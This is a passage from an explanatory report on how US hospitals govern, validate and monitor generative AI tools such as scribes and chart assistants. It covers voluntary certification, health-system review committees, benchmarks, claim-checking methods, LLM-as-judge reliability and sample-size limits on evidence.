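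| Element | What a hospital should do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance structures | Write rules for AI, give named people with suitable expertise responsibility for it, and keep the board informed |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Protect patient data, tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and seek consent where appropriate |
| Data security and data use | Encrypt data, limit access, plan for breaches, and restrict by contract what vendors may do with data |
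| Ongoing quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, validate it locally, and keep checking it after launch, with more checks for riskier tools |
| Voluntary, blinded safety reporting | Report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body so that others can learn from them |
| Risk and bias assessment | Find out a tool's known limits and whether its developer tested it on patients like the hospital's own |
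| Education and training | Train staff for their role, and tell them what each tool is for and where its limits are |

*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican et al.) points out that the guidance is non-binding. CHAI (2025) says each organisation can interpret local validation and monitoring flexibly. A 25-bed hospital can therefore use the guidance, but two hospitals could follow it and test the same AI scribe very differently. One might have clinicians compare 200 draft notes with the recordings, while the other asks ten doctors whether they like the notes.

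Hospitals can now report AI errors to ECRI, a patient safety organisation that extended its reporting network to cover such errors in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). These reports can reveal a type of failure that one hospital would see only once. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how many notes were correct.

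The National Academy of Medicine, which advises on health policy, cannot enforce its recommendations either. It considers the quality of generated text subjective. This complicates the call for quality monitoring, because a hospital has to decide what a good note is before it can tell whether notes are getting worse.

### The certification and the playbooks

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. According to DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), the review covers governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, evaluation of tools for safety and effectiveness, and transparency with education and training. For example, reviewers may look for a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses or a plan to deal with biased algorithms.

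The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate any AI product. A certified hospital could still use an AI scribe that omits important symptoms, though it should be more likely to notice. Vendors can't properly cite a customer's certificate as evidence that their tool works.

CHAI released governance playbooks alongside the certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The partners had planned the playbooks as a more practical version of the guidance, drawing on workshops with hospitals of different sizes and regions. They originally planned to base the certification on the finished playbooks and open it to the more than 22,000 organisations the Joint Commission already accredits or certifies.

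Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. No total number of certified organizations appears to have been published since then. The health system compares the process to a hospital survey in which each tool is traced, according to DHInsights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). Its chief medical informatics officer told Healthcare Dive that it had been refining its AI systems for years, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital starting from nothing would fare.

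URAC and the American College of Radiology also have AI accreditation programmes. URAC gave its first health care AI accreditations in August 2026 to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology's programme is for radiology facilities and will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

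### Are voluntary standards enough?

Jonathan Perlin, who heads the Joint Commission, presents the guidance as a way for health care organisations to govern themselves while AI changes health care quickly and on a scale he has never seen as a leader. Guidance can be revised as AI changes, while a federal rule takes years. ONC's label is an example of this problem, because it was designed largely around predictive models and lasted less than two years. William Walders, the Joint Commission's digital chief, told Healthcare Dive that organisations at any stage of AI governance could adopt the certification. Both men are promoting their own organisation's product, but that doesn't affect whether the argument about speed is right.

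Nonalgorithmic argues the opposite, that with the label gone, monitoring will happen only if hospitals do it themselves. The essay contrasts this with WISeR, a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation in which CMS did check the vendors. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of this only through a lawsuit seeking the records.

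Under WISeR in Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The 22-point difference is not an error rate, because an AI that passes uncertain requests to a clinician may be working as intended. Nonalgorithmic presents the difference as reviewers reversing more than half of what the AI did not approve. The compliance demands are better evidence than these approval figures that outside checks find problems vendors don't report voluntarily.

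The case against relying on voluntary standards is stronger for hospitals that would never apply for a certificate. In the 2024 national survey, some of the hospitals already using generative AI ran no checks on most of their predictive models. Laws and guidance describe what those hospitals should do but provide no evidence of what they actually do. A certificate gives better evidence because reviewers examine the organisation, but they examine only organisations that apply.

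## Governance documents: who approves, owns and can stop a tool

US law leaves hospitals largely free to decide whether an AI scribe is good enough to use. A governance committee usually makes that decision, and hospital policy determines who is responsible for the tool afterwards. Several health systems have published descriptions of how they do this. These are good evidence of who can approve or stop a tool, but weak evidence of how often anyone does so, because they mostly describe how the process was meant to work.

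### What happens when an update goes wrong

Suppose a hospital's AI scribe works well for six months, then the vendor switches to a newer language model and some draft notes start to contain wrong drug doses. How quickly the hospital reacts depends on arrangements it made before launch. Joyce and colleagues describe most of these in their Duke white paper, which draws on a September 2025 workshop with health systems, vendors and federal officials.

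A hospital needs a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in use, with each tool's purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. A pharmacist who notices three wrong doses, for example, would first use the inventory to find out that an AI tool drafted the notes. Many health systems also record the model version, approval status and known risks.

The pharmacist finds the scribe's two owners in the inventory. The clinical owner judges how dangerous the errors are, and the technology owner asks the vendor what changed on Monday. Owners also have to know what data a tool relies on. Lubell reports in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails* that an AI agent at Rush University System for Health in Chicago gave out clinic hours that were two or three days out of date. The hours were outdated because clinics emailed changes to the marketing department, which then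 emailed them to the website provider, but the error looked like a hallucination. Rush's chief information officer, Jeff Gautney, expects the departments that use a tool, rather than IT, to notice when it starts to drift.

Ideally, the owners would have known about the new model before Monday. A contract that requires the vendor to announce such changes in advance gives the owners time to repeat the original tests. If the change is large enough, the governance team may review the scribe again.

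Joyce and colleagues also want hospitals to set safety thresholds before launch and to plan how staff will work if someone switches the tool off. Doctors who have relied on an AI scribe for months may have nobody else to write their notes. Serious events go to the governance committee and senior leaders, but a hospital whose committee meets monthly also needs someone who can pause a tool the same day.

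Hospitals can sort tools into risk tiers by how severe and how likely the harm would be, then rely on only user feedback and occasional reviews for the lowest tier. AI scribes are hard to place because vendors sell them as help with paperwork, but a wrong dose in a note can injure someone. The white paper recommends treating language models used in or near clinical care as a meaningful risk.

Practice lags behind this advice. Joyce and colleagues report that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking, that no procedures for keeping patients safe from AI errors are widely used, and that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate the risks. Existing checklists don't necessarily settle who is accountable. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checkpoint 2* (2025), for example, does not prescribe roles and responsibilities, so each hospital has to work out who does what.

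### Four health systems compared

| Health system | Who takes part | What a proposed tool has to go through | Published timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Data scientists, clinicians, IT, finance staff and ethicists assess; a group that includes executives decides | Estimates of usefulness and cost, an ethics review, then plans for launch and monitoring | 30 days for the ethics review, by design |
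| Duke | A clinical owner and a model owner for each tool; an oversight committee | Tests on past data, then a silent evaluation | January to April 2026 for Scout's security review and final confirmations |
| Presbyterian | A governance committee, a data access and security committee, legal and compliance staff | Clinical validation in a pilot | None |
| Bryan Health | A workgroup with leaders from five specialist groups | Up to five assessments of 12 questions each | None |

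Stanford has published the most detail. Its Responsible AI Lifecycle, set up in 2023, contains the rules for risk tiers, assessments and monitoring. The main assessment is called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. Stanford first asks whether the tool is worth having, then what it would take to run, and finally how to measure its effect.

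The first stage includes a simulation of the work that follows the AI's output. If a model flags 40 patients a day for a team that can see 10, adding a nurse might help more than making the model more accurate. Financial analysts also estimate the cost of the tool and of the extra work. Whoever proposes the tool supplies information, but specialists in each area assess the tool.

HEAL-AI, a Stanford group, carries out the ethics review. Its *Our Process* describes interviews with eight to ten people for each tool: those proposing it, those who would use it, and patients. A standing panel of patients, whom the group trains in the basics of AI, discusses the tool and reviews the draft report. The final report goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the tool goes ahead.

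Stanford's senior executives attend these committees instead of sending deputies, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Stanford has a chief data scientist but no chief AI officer, because its leaders don't think making AI work is one person's job.

It is less clear which tools get the full assessment. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI*, a web page for patients, presents FURM as a step before adopting any new AI tool. Magnus, in *AI Governance at Stanford*, also lists it as required for every system proposed for deployment. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* quotes Stanford's Dr. Shah as saying that AI transcription of a Zoom meeting wouldn't need a FURM assessment, and that the lifecycle determines which tools do. Exempting meeting transcripts is sensible,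 but it makes the initial sorting important, because a scribe in an exam room also transcribes a conversation and its output ends up in a patient's record.

Duke's committee oversees algorithm-based clinical decision support (ABCDS). According to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a tool passes through four phases with checkpoints. Developers first test it on past data. It then enters a silent evaluation, running on current patients' data without affecting their care.

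Duke designed this process for prediction models, whose scores can be kept hidden until the outcomes are known. A chart assistant can't be run silently in this way because it produces no answer until someone asks a question. Duke therefore started Scout under a research protocol instead, and Duke has separate evidence thresholds for shared prompts.

*How Presbyterian Built a Governance-First Strategy for AI* (Cheney, 2026) reports that Presbyterian Healthcare Services in New Mexico first tried to build its own decision support in Epic, but the tool became too complex and needed multiple alerts. Presbyterian then piloted a product called RhythmX in primary care, partly to validate it independently of the vendor. Clinicians liked it, which was a primary consideration in the decision to expand. The article doesn't include the validation results.

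Bryan Health, a Nebraska system, added AI review to its existing IT processes. Joyce and colleagues describe a central workgroup that decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups covering clinical care, IT and security, legal matters, quality, and data analytics each assess it using their own 12 questions. The workgroup combines the answers into one risk profile for the team installing the tool. In March 2026, Bryan was still defining how to oversee tools after launch.

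A governance committee can stop only the tools within its scope. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the committee does not oversee models without a clear connection to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will be paid, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. A generative tool that suggests billing codes could be excluded too, even though it reads clinical notes and its mistakes could affect a patient's bill.

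Published refusals are much harder to find than published procedures. Stanford comes closest to publishing a refusal rate. When Callahan and colleagues reported on the first six tools it assessed, two had moved into planning and implementation. The other four had not necessarily been refused, because an assessment can also recommend changes that would allow a tool to proceed. HEAL-AI acknowledges that it sometimes helps Stanford reject tools, but does not name them. Duke had 52 models under oversight when it published its framework in 2022, but that figure doesn't show how many it had turned away.

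### A maturity model, and little evidence on outcomes

These structures need specialists that many hospitals don't employ. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed published governance frameworks and found that most of them suited large academic health systems. They then created the five-level Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA).

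| Level | Intended for | Typical governance | Staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Organisations starting to explore AI | Existing leaders decide, relying on vendors' claims | Basic IT, vendor support |
| 2. Defined | The ideal minimum for anyone with AI in use | A committee of clinical and IT staff, written criteria for choosing vendors, regular reviews | An IT department, clinical informatics, quality improvement and contract staff |
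| 3. Established | Community and regional systems | A committee with defined roles, independent validation, thresholds for intervening | A data science team, a central data warehouse, dedicated AI staff |
| 4. Advanced | Major academic centres | An executive AI officer, real-time monitoring | Research teams, an AI ethics committee, advanced computing |
| 5. Leading | Top research institutions | A centre that helps set industry standards | An AI governance institute, top-level research staff |

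An organisation scores itself in seven areas, and its lowest score sets its overall level. Suppose a regional hospital has a strong committee and tests every tool itself, but learns of problems only when users complain. Monitoring that depends on complaints is Level 1, so the hospital is at Level 1 overall. This rule is useful because even good testing can't reveal the effects of a later model update.

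The levels are a matter of judgement. On a strict reading of the table, Stanford could not get past Level 3 because it has no executive AI officer, which seems more like a flaw in the criterion than in Stanford's governance.

No one has shown that reaching a higher level makes care safer. Hussein and colleagues found little evidence on whether any governance framework leads to better outcomes and recommend randomised trials. Simply comparing hospitals would be misleading because those with the strongest committees also tend to have more money and specialists. A health system could instead randomly assign proposed low-risk tools to a full or short review, then compare errors, delays and later use.

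A second review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about the literature. It found 19 frameworks from several countries, only six of them from primary studies. Seventeen scored three or less on a seven-point scale for implementability, which covers factors such as feasibility and required resources. Duke's framework scored two, although Duke was already using it to oversee dozens of models. The low scores therefore show mainly that the documents leave out what another hospital would need to copy them.

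### Bought tools and features that arrive in an update

Most hospitals buy their AI, but evaluation of outside products was among the least discussed topics in the frameworks that Hussein and colleagues reviewed. A hospital can ask a vendor how it designed and tested the tool, what limitations it knows of, and how it will monitor performance. Joyce and colleagues particularly want vendors to disclose when they add AI to a product the hospital already has. They also want an agreed process for reporting safety problems, with the clinical owner involved. All of this belongs in the contract, especially once the federal AI label ends.

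*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* adds that the committee should make sure developers supply manuals, training and safety guidelines. It also recommends periodic audits for unexpected changes in performance.

Vendor documents can't show whether a tool fits a particular department. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* recommends finding the exact step at which the AI's advice would appear, then asking whether staff could act on it given queues for CT scans and the number of people on shift. UW Health requires both vendors' models and its own to be validated on UW Health data.

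Features from the EHR supplier are harder to control because the hospital has already bought the software. Many hospitals also prefer them. Cedars-Sinai's chief information officer, Craig Kwiatkowski, said in Healthcare IT News' *Cedars-Sinai CIO's tips to ensure genAI is fair, appropriate, valid, effective* that his organisation typically uses what its Epic and Oracle systems offer where it can. That saves integration work, but a feature can seem safe just because the supplier is familiar.

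Hospitals can leave such features off. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 Epic AI features and planned to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*). Parkview, by contrast, turned on 18 at once. Memorial's decision is a rare named example of a hospital using its power to delay such features, though it did not reject them.

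A feature may also gain capabilities after approval. In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which lets its AI agents find information and perform tasks in other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). An inventory entry reading "answers questions about appointments" would be out of date once the agent could act in a separate scheduling app. The entry needs to list the systems the agent can reach and what it may change in them.

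Clinicians can now query patient charts without leaving ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bruce's *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (2026) reports that Kwiatkowski and four other health system technology chiefs shared a condition for trusting the Epic integration.

Each answer now depends on three organisations. If ChatGPT omits a patient's penicillin allergy, the connection may have failed to pass it on, the model may have received it but left it out, or the hospital may have recorded it in the wrong place. The hospital needs to know in advance who will investigate. It also has to decide what clinicians may use the tool for. Joyce and colleagues say the deployment team should define the range of uses for a general-purpose tool and test it across that range.

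### Too slow or too lenient?

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* warns that a single set of AI rules for a whole institution may be so restrictive that researchers and teachers work around it, or so permissive that clinical tools go live without proper oversight.

The case against slow committees is stronger now that staff have alternatives. A doctor who has waited six months for an approved chart assistant can use a public chatbot instead. When OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, the research firm Gartner warned that medical staff might bypass IT governance entirely (Gartner's *ChatGPT for Clinicians Forces Urgent AI Enablement* (2026)). Patient data could then end up in a tool that the hospital has no contract for and can't switch off.

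One response is to approve good tools sooner. Lubell reports that Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, told a panel that people will use an approved tool if it is effective. Another response is to reserve long reviews for risky systems. Stanford's university IT department, which is separate from its hospitals, starts the review of every AI system with a self-service checklist and adds a data risk assessment for high-risk systems and unapproved outside products. Stanford University IT's *Governance Framework* presents this as a way to avoid a bottleneck.

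Published timelines don't suggest that committees cause most of the delay. Stanford spent more than two years developing ChatEHR, then launched it system-wide in September 2025, the month after executives saw the pilot results. At Duke, Scout received its last confirmations within 24 days of its security approval. But both were prominent in-house projects with strong support. A nurse proposing a discharge tool might wait much longer, and no health system described here has published its average waiting time.

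The opposite criticism is that committees approve tools without enough testing, or never review them. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* argues that health systems often implement AI without thorough governance, which can burden clinicians and harm patients. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, Dyrda (2026) reports that clinical leaders at major health systems think investment is outpacing strategic discipline.

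At Stanford, only two of six tools had moved forward, and UW Health has a rule on local data. These examples show that a committee can demand evidence, but both come from academic centres. Weak testing is the better-documented problem because of the national survey's figures on unchecked predictive models, although those figures are only indirect evidence about generative tools.

Both charges can be true of the same hospital. It might require a nurse to answer 60 questions about a proposal but ask none about a feature in an EHR update. Requiring every new feature to be listed in the inventory before anyone turns it on would help, and the hospital could then approve low-risk features quickly.

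### What governance costs

Health systems publish far more about the cost of running AI than about the cost of governing it. Shah and colleagues put the language model bill for ChatEHR's chat interface at about $1,500 a month but give no figure for the staff time spent developing it. Rush's Gautney warns that agents can quickly consume more resources than planned, which can raise the bill.

A research award from PCORI, which funds studies of what works for patients, helped Stanford build its ethics review, according to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. The review needs only a small team without deep technical knowledge of machine learning, and Stanford shares its interview guides and templates. Another hospital could therefore copy the method cheaply, but it would still need time for eight to ten interviews per tool.

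Suppose a hospital wanted to put 50 new EHR features through Bryan's five assessments, and each assessment took one hour. The forms alone would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. Meetings, local testing and monitoring would add to that. Sorting the features first might reduce the full reviews to ten and the time on forms to 50 hours, but only if someone with enough expertise did the sorting.

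Small hospitals may not have that person. Hussein and colleagues note that many community systems employ analysts for routine quality reports but no data scientists, and some outsource much of their IT, including the EHR. Even Level 2 calls for clinical informatics and contract staff. A 25-bed hospital could still keep a list of its tools, name a doctor and an IT contact for each, and have its existing quality committee review them. It could also require notice of model changes and make sure its staff know how to turn each tool off.

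Larger systems could take on some of the remaining work. Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals share selected information from their inventories, such as known risks and safety events. Before signing a contract, a rural hospital could then learn that a particular scribe tends to get doses wrong. Its clinicians would still need to check some of the scribe's drafts against their own visits, because its patients, accents and note templates may differ from the reporting hospital's.

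## Tests before launch: benchmarks, local validation and their limits

Whether a tool has a fixed task largely determines how much a hospital can learn about it before clinicians rely on the tool. A hospital can score a tool that screens patients for hospice against a set of agreed answers. With an assistant that answers questions about patients' charts, the hospital can test only the questions it anticipates.

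### What a benchmark score covers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The best-known medical benchmarks use exam questions, and by 2025 models answered about 99% of one such set correctly. Unlike tidy exam questions, patients' records are full of shorthand, contradictions and copied text. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used data from real records. Nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated cases, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

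MedHELM tries to test language models on the work that clinicians and hospital staff actually do. Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff, and assembled benchmarks to cover them. Each test item gives the model some material, such as a clinical note, and a standard instruction. Software compares numerical and multiple-choice answers with the correct ones. Three language models each grade the accuracy, completeness and clarity of free-text answers from 1 to 5, and an answer's score is the average of its nine grades.

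The first version of MedHELM (Bedi et al.) had 35 benchmarks and Stanford later counted 37, so most of its 121 medical tasks have no test of their own. MedHELM sorted the tasks into 22 groups, 15 of which had a single benchmark. A hospital that wants a tool to draft insurance appeals might find that the nearest benchmark tests something else, such as assigning billing codes.

The scores also need careful interpretation. In 2025, the nine models that Bedi and colleagues tested scored 0.74 to 0.85 out of 1 on writing clinical notes but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work. Newer models have since replaced all nine. Part of the gap between the two kinds of task may come from the scoring, because language models graded free text such as notes, while software compared billing codes with a fixed list.

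Fourteen of the 35 datasets are private. That helps keep the answers out of models' training data, but it also prevents other hospitals from rerunning those tests on a product they are about to buy.

### An open chat window and a fixed task

Stanford used early MedHELM results to choose models for its chart assistant, ChatEHR, but Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could cover everything users would ask. Logs from the first three months support this conclusion. Software sorted the questions into 849 clusters of medical tasks, and only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched a task on MedHELM's list.

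Even requests in the same category can differ enough that a model could do well on one and badly on another. Stanford's sorting instructions, for example, put a request to summarise a chart with a focus on back pain in the same category as a request for everything relevant since August 2025.

Before launching ChatEHR, Stanford tested what it could predict about its use. To choose the standing instructions, the team wrote three versions and tried each on five questions about ten patients. One physician scored the 150 answers, and the team chose the version with the highest total. This was a reasonable way to choose between drafts, but ten patients are too few to show that the chosen version was safe. The team also expected summaries to be a common request, so it measured their quality before launch. Summaries were later the most frequent task, at about 30% of questions.

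An automation is much easier to test. Stanford's truth sets specify the patients, the part of each patient's record the model sees, the prompt, and the answers clinicians agreed on.

In an invented example, a hospital builds a truth set of 200 charts to test a tool that screens for hospice eligibility, and 20 of the patients are eligible. The tool flags 30 patients, 18 of whom are eligible. It finds 90% of the eligible patients, and 60% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy of 93% means little, because a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate.

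Which mistakes matter more depends on the task. Stanford designed its screen for surgical infections to miss as few as possible, accepting many false alarms. Stanford aims for trained reviewers to confirm about 10% of the flagged cases.

Stanford also adds clinicians' verdicts from daily use to its truth sets, which keeps the sets current. Verdicts on flagged patients can't identify the eligible patients a screen missed, so someone also has to read the charts it didn't flag.

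A truth set works less well for summaries, because many summaries of the same chart can be acceptable. In an early Stanford pilot, six nurses rated draft shift summaries for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm. Checking every statement in a summary against the record is a more detailed method.

### Counting unsupported claims

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, developed the method that Stanford later adapted for ChatEHR. It works like this:

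1. A language model splits the summary into single statements, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease".
2. It splits the patient's notes into single facts in the same way.
3. For each statement, search software retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the largest version tested.
4. A language model compares the statement with those facts and marks it as supported, not supported or not addressed.

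One example is an AI-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The software marked 27 of the summary's 30 statements as supported. The summary attributed his intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, he was intubated for a procedure. The summary also mentioned vomiting, which did not appear in the retrieved notes.

Stanford's version is coarser because it checks 500-character passages rather than single statements. It compares each passage with up to 200 similar passages from the record. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in the passage and explains its answer in one or two sentences. A second prompt sorts the problems described in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies. Because the explanations are this short however many errors a passage contains, some errors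 may go uncounted.

| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The number of unsupported claims per summary varied widely around the average. After launch, half the summaries had at most one, so the other half must have averaged between 3.7 and 4.7. Most of the pilot errors that people reviewed involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or misread care plans, such as mistaking a lung investigation for a heart investigation.

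The small fall after launch isn't good evidence that ChatEHR improved, because the number of users had grown from about 150 to more than 1,000, and they may have asked for different summaries. Stanford's leaders saw the pilot's findings in August 2025 and approved the launch, but Shah and colleagues don't say what rate would have been too high.

It is also hard to tell how many of these claims were really wrong, because Shah and colleagues don't report how many statements a typical summary contained or how often clinicians agreed with the adapted software. If the software wrongly rejected 5% of correct statements, it would still flag an average of 1.5 claims as unsupported in a flawless summary of 30 statements.

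Clinicians' judgements are an unreliable standard for identifying errors. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label each statement, and for single statements from AI-written summaries they agreed 88.5% of the time. Where at least one clinician had marked the statement as not supported, agreement fell to 34%. Some fall was inevitable, because this group excludes every statement that all three accepted, but the clinicians still seldom all agreed that a statement was an error.

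The software matched the clinicians' final labels for 88.8% of these statements, but most of the statements were correct, so software that approved everything would also have scored well. It also tended to choose "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". If Stanford's version does the same, some of the errors it labels inaccuracies are really hallucinations, and the combined total is more reliable than the split between the two.

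### Omissions, importance and errors in the record

Neither version of the method can detect omissions, such as the missing blood in the invented note about the woman with a cough.

In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) measured omissions directly. They had a language model use the records of 68 Stanford patients to write questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. Physicians checked the questions and answers, and 508 pairs remained. The researchers then counted how many facts from each reference answer appeared in a model's response.

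The best of nine models included 78% of those facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in the responses, so omission was a much bigger problem than fabrication. Models did worse when an answer required information from several hospital visits. When asked about one patient's pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two earlier episodes linked to alcohol but omitted two later admissions in which a key blood test was normal. A doctor who read only that answer could settle on the wrong explanation for the patient's pain.

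Some of these omissions are a matter of taste. Physicians approved several valid answers for each of 87 questions. Scoring each response against the most favourable one raised the share of facts found by 12 percentage points on average but did not eliminate omissions.

At 99.2% support, a summary of 30 statements would contain about 0.24 unsupported claims on average, roughly a tenth of Stanford's rate for ChatEHR. The two evaluations used different models, tasks and checks, so neither figure is a reliable error rate for chart assistants in general. Long summaries may be harder than focused questions, and Cahoon and colleagues accepted a fact if their software found support for it anywhere in the notes.

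Neither count weights errors by severity. A missing penicillin allergy and a missing appointment date each count as one omitted fact. Stanford's second prompt does ask for the worst harm an unedited summary could cause, from none to death, but Shah and colleagues report no results for it.

Both methods also rely on the record being accurate. Suppose the woman with the cough took 20 mg of lisinopril until last year and now takes 10 mg. A summary that gives her current dose as 20 mg might pass because an old note supports it. Doctors copy old notes into new ones, so an outdated dose can appear dozens of times.

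One advantage of local validation over a public benchmark is that the hospital can ask clinicians who know the patients or how local notes are written. Cahoon and colleagues offer a way to build such tests with less physician review. Once physicians had approved their question generator, the team ran it on admissions from 2026 without further review, and one model's score barely changed (0.70, against 0.73 on the original set). Another hospital could build a test from its own notes in the same way, but it would first have to check that the generated questions and answers were sound there.

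### Using one language model to grade another

Checking by hand is slow. Chung's clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements three times each, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary of 30 statements. Many evaluations therefore use LLM-as-judge, in which one language model scores the output of another.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies of the practice. Agreement with human experts depended heavily on the task:

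| Task | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Semi-structured assessments | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.47 to 0.71 |

The studies used different statistics, so these ranges are only a rough guide. Low agreement on complex reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the judge is inaccurate, because physicians also disagree with each other about such cases.

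In MedHELM, for example, a jury of three models reached 0.47 agreement with clinicians, while pairs of clinicians reached 0.43. But the comparison covered only 56 test items, and the jury's true agreement could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. That is too uncertain to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians. For clinical notes alone, the jury's agreement was 0.31, compared with 0.46 for clinicians and 0.45 for a crude count of overlapping words. The samples are too small to rank the methods, but the results give a hospital little reason to let such a jury approve an AI scribe.

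A more serious weakness is that the judge may make the same errors as the model it grades. If both misinterpret an abbreviation in the same way, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct. GPT models served as judges in 36 of the 49 studies and were the only family used in 27 of those. Language models can also favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or text from their own family. MedHELM's three judges were also among the nine models it ranked, although averaging their scores should reduce any favouritism.

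Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time. By the formulas Li and colleagues use, a majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, which Li and colleagues consider plausible for models from one family, the vote would be wrong about 11% of the time.

Few of the studies looked for these problems. Thirty-six did not test for any bias, and 13 involved no human experts. None examined whether a judge could tell a minor error from a life-threatening one, or whether its scores stayed stable over time. A hospital that tracks the rate of unsupported claims for a year could therefore see it rise because the judge had changed, even though the summaries were as good as before.

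A hospital can test an AI judge before relying on it by planting known errors in correct summaries, such as a tenfold overdose or a deleted allergy, and counting how many the judge detects. Duke uses a language model only as a first screen when checking its chart assistant, Scout, and a person reviews each problem before the team reports it as fact.

### Duke's evidence ladder for saved prompts

Duke's rules for sharing a saved Scout prompt demand more evidence as more people use it. Yeh and colleagues describe four stages:

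| Who uses the prompt | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Its author | No extra tests, but the author checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 people | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least five patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 people | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety; teaching material; results sent to Duke's innovation institute |
| Everyone eligible | Governance approval, with continuing automated fact checks, comparisons across cases and audits by a language model |

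With five cases, a success rate above 85% means five out of five, because four would be only 80%. But five successes are weak evidence that the true rate is that high. A prompt that worked only 55% of the time would still pass all five cases about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 55%.

The same calculation shows how slowly certainty grows:

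| Successes with no failure | Failure rate that remains possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Duke would need 19 straight successes to be confident that a prompt's true success rate is at least 85%. The next stage has 30 runs, which is enough if none fails, but Yeh and colleagues don't give a pass mark for it. If the 85% mark still applied, a prompt with 26 successes out of 30 would pass, even though its true failure rate could be as high as 28%.

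These figures also assume that the cases are independent and typical of later use. Thirty runs on six patients provide less evidence than 30 runs on 30 patients. A manual review during Scout's randomised trial found no fabricated content in 187 claims. Even if those claims were independent and typical of later use, the fabrication rate could still be as high as 1.6%. Claims from the same answer are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

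Rare errors are easy to miss. Yeh and colleagues do not report how often Duke's discharge prompt added up medication doses incorrectly. If the error affected 5% of patients, a test on five patients would have a 77% chance of missing it, and a test on 30 would have a 21% chance.

Developers can find some failures without sampling answers. In May 2026 Duke's developers found that if part of Scout's search crashed at the wrong moment, Scout could in principle write an answer with no evidence behind it. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two automated tests that run before every release. Code can block an answer that has no evidence, but it can't guarantee that an answer represents its evidence correctly.

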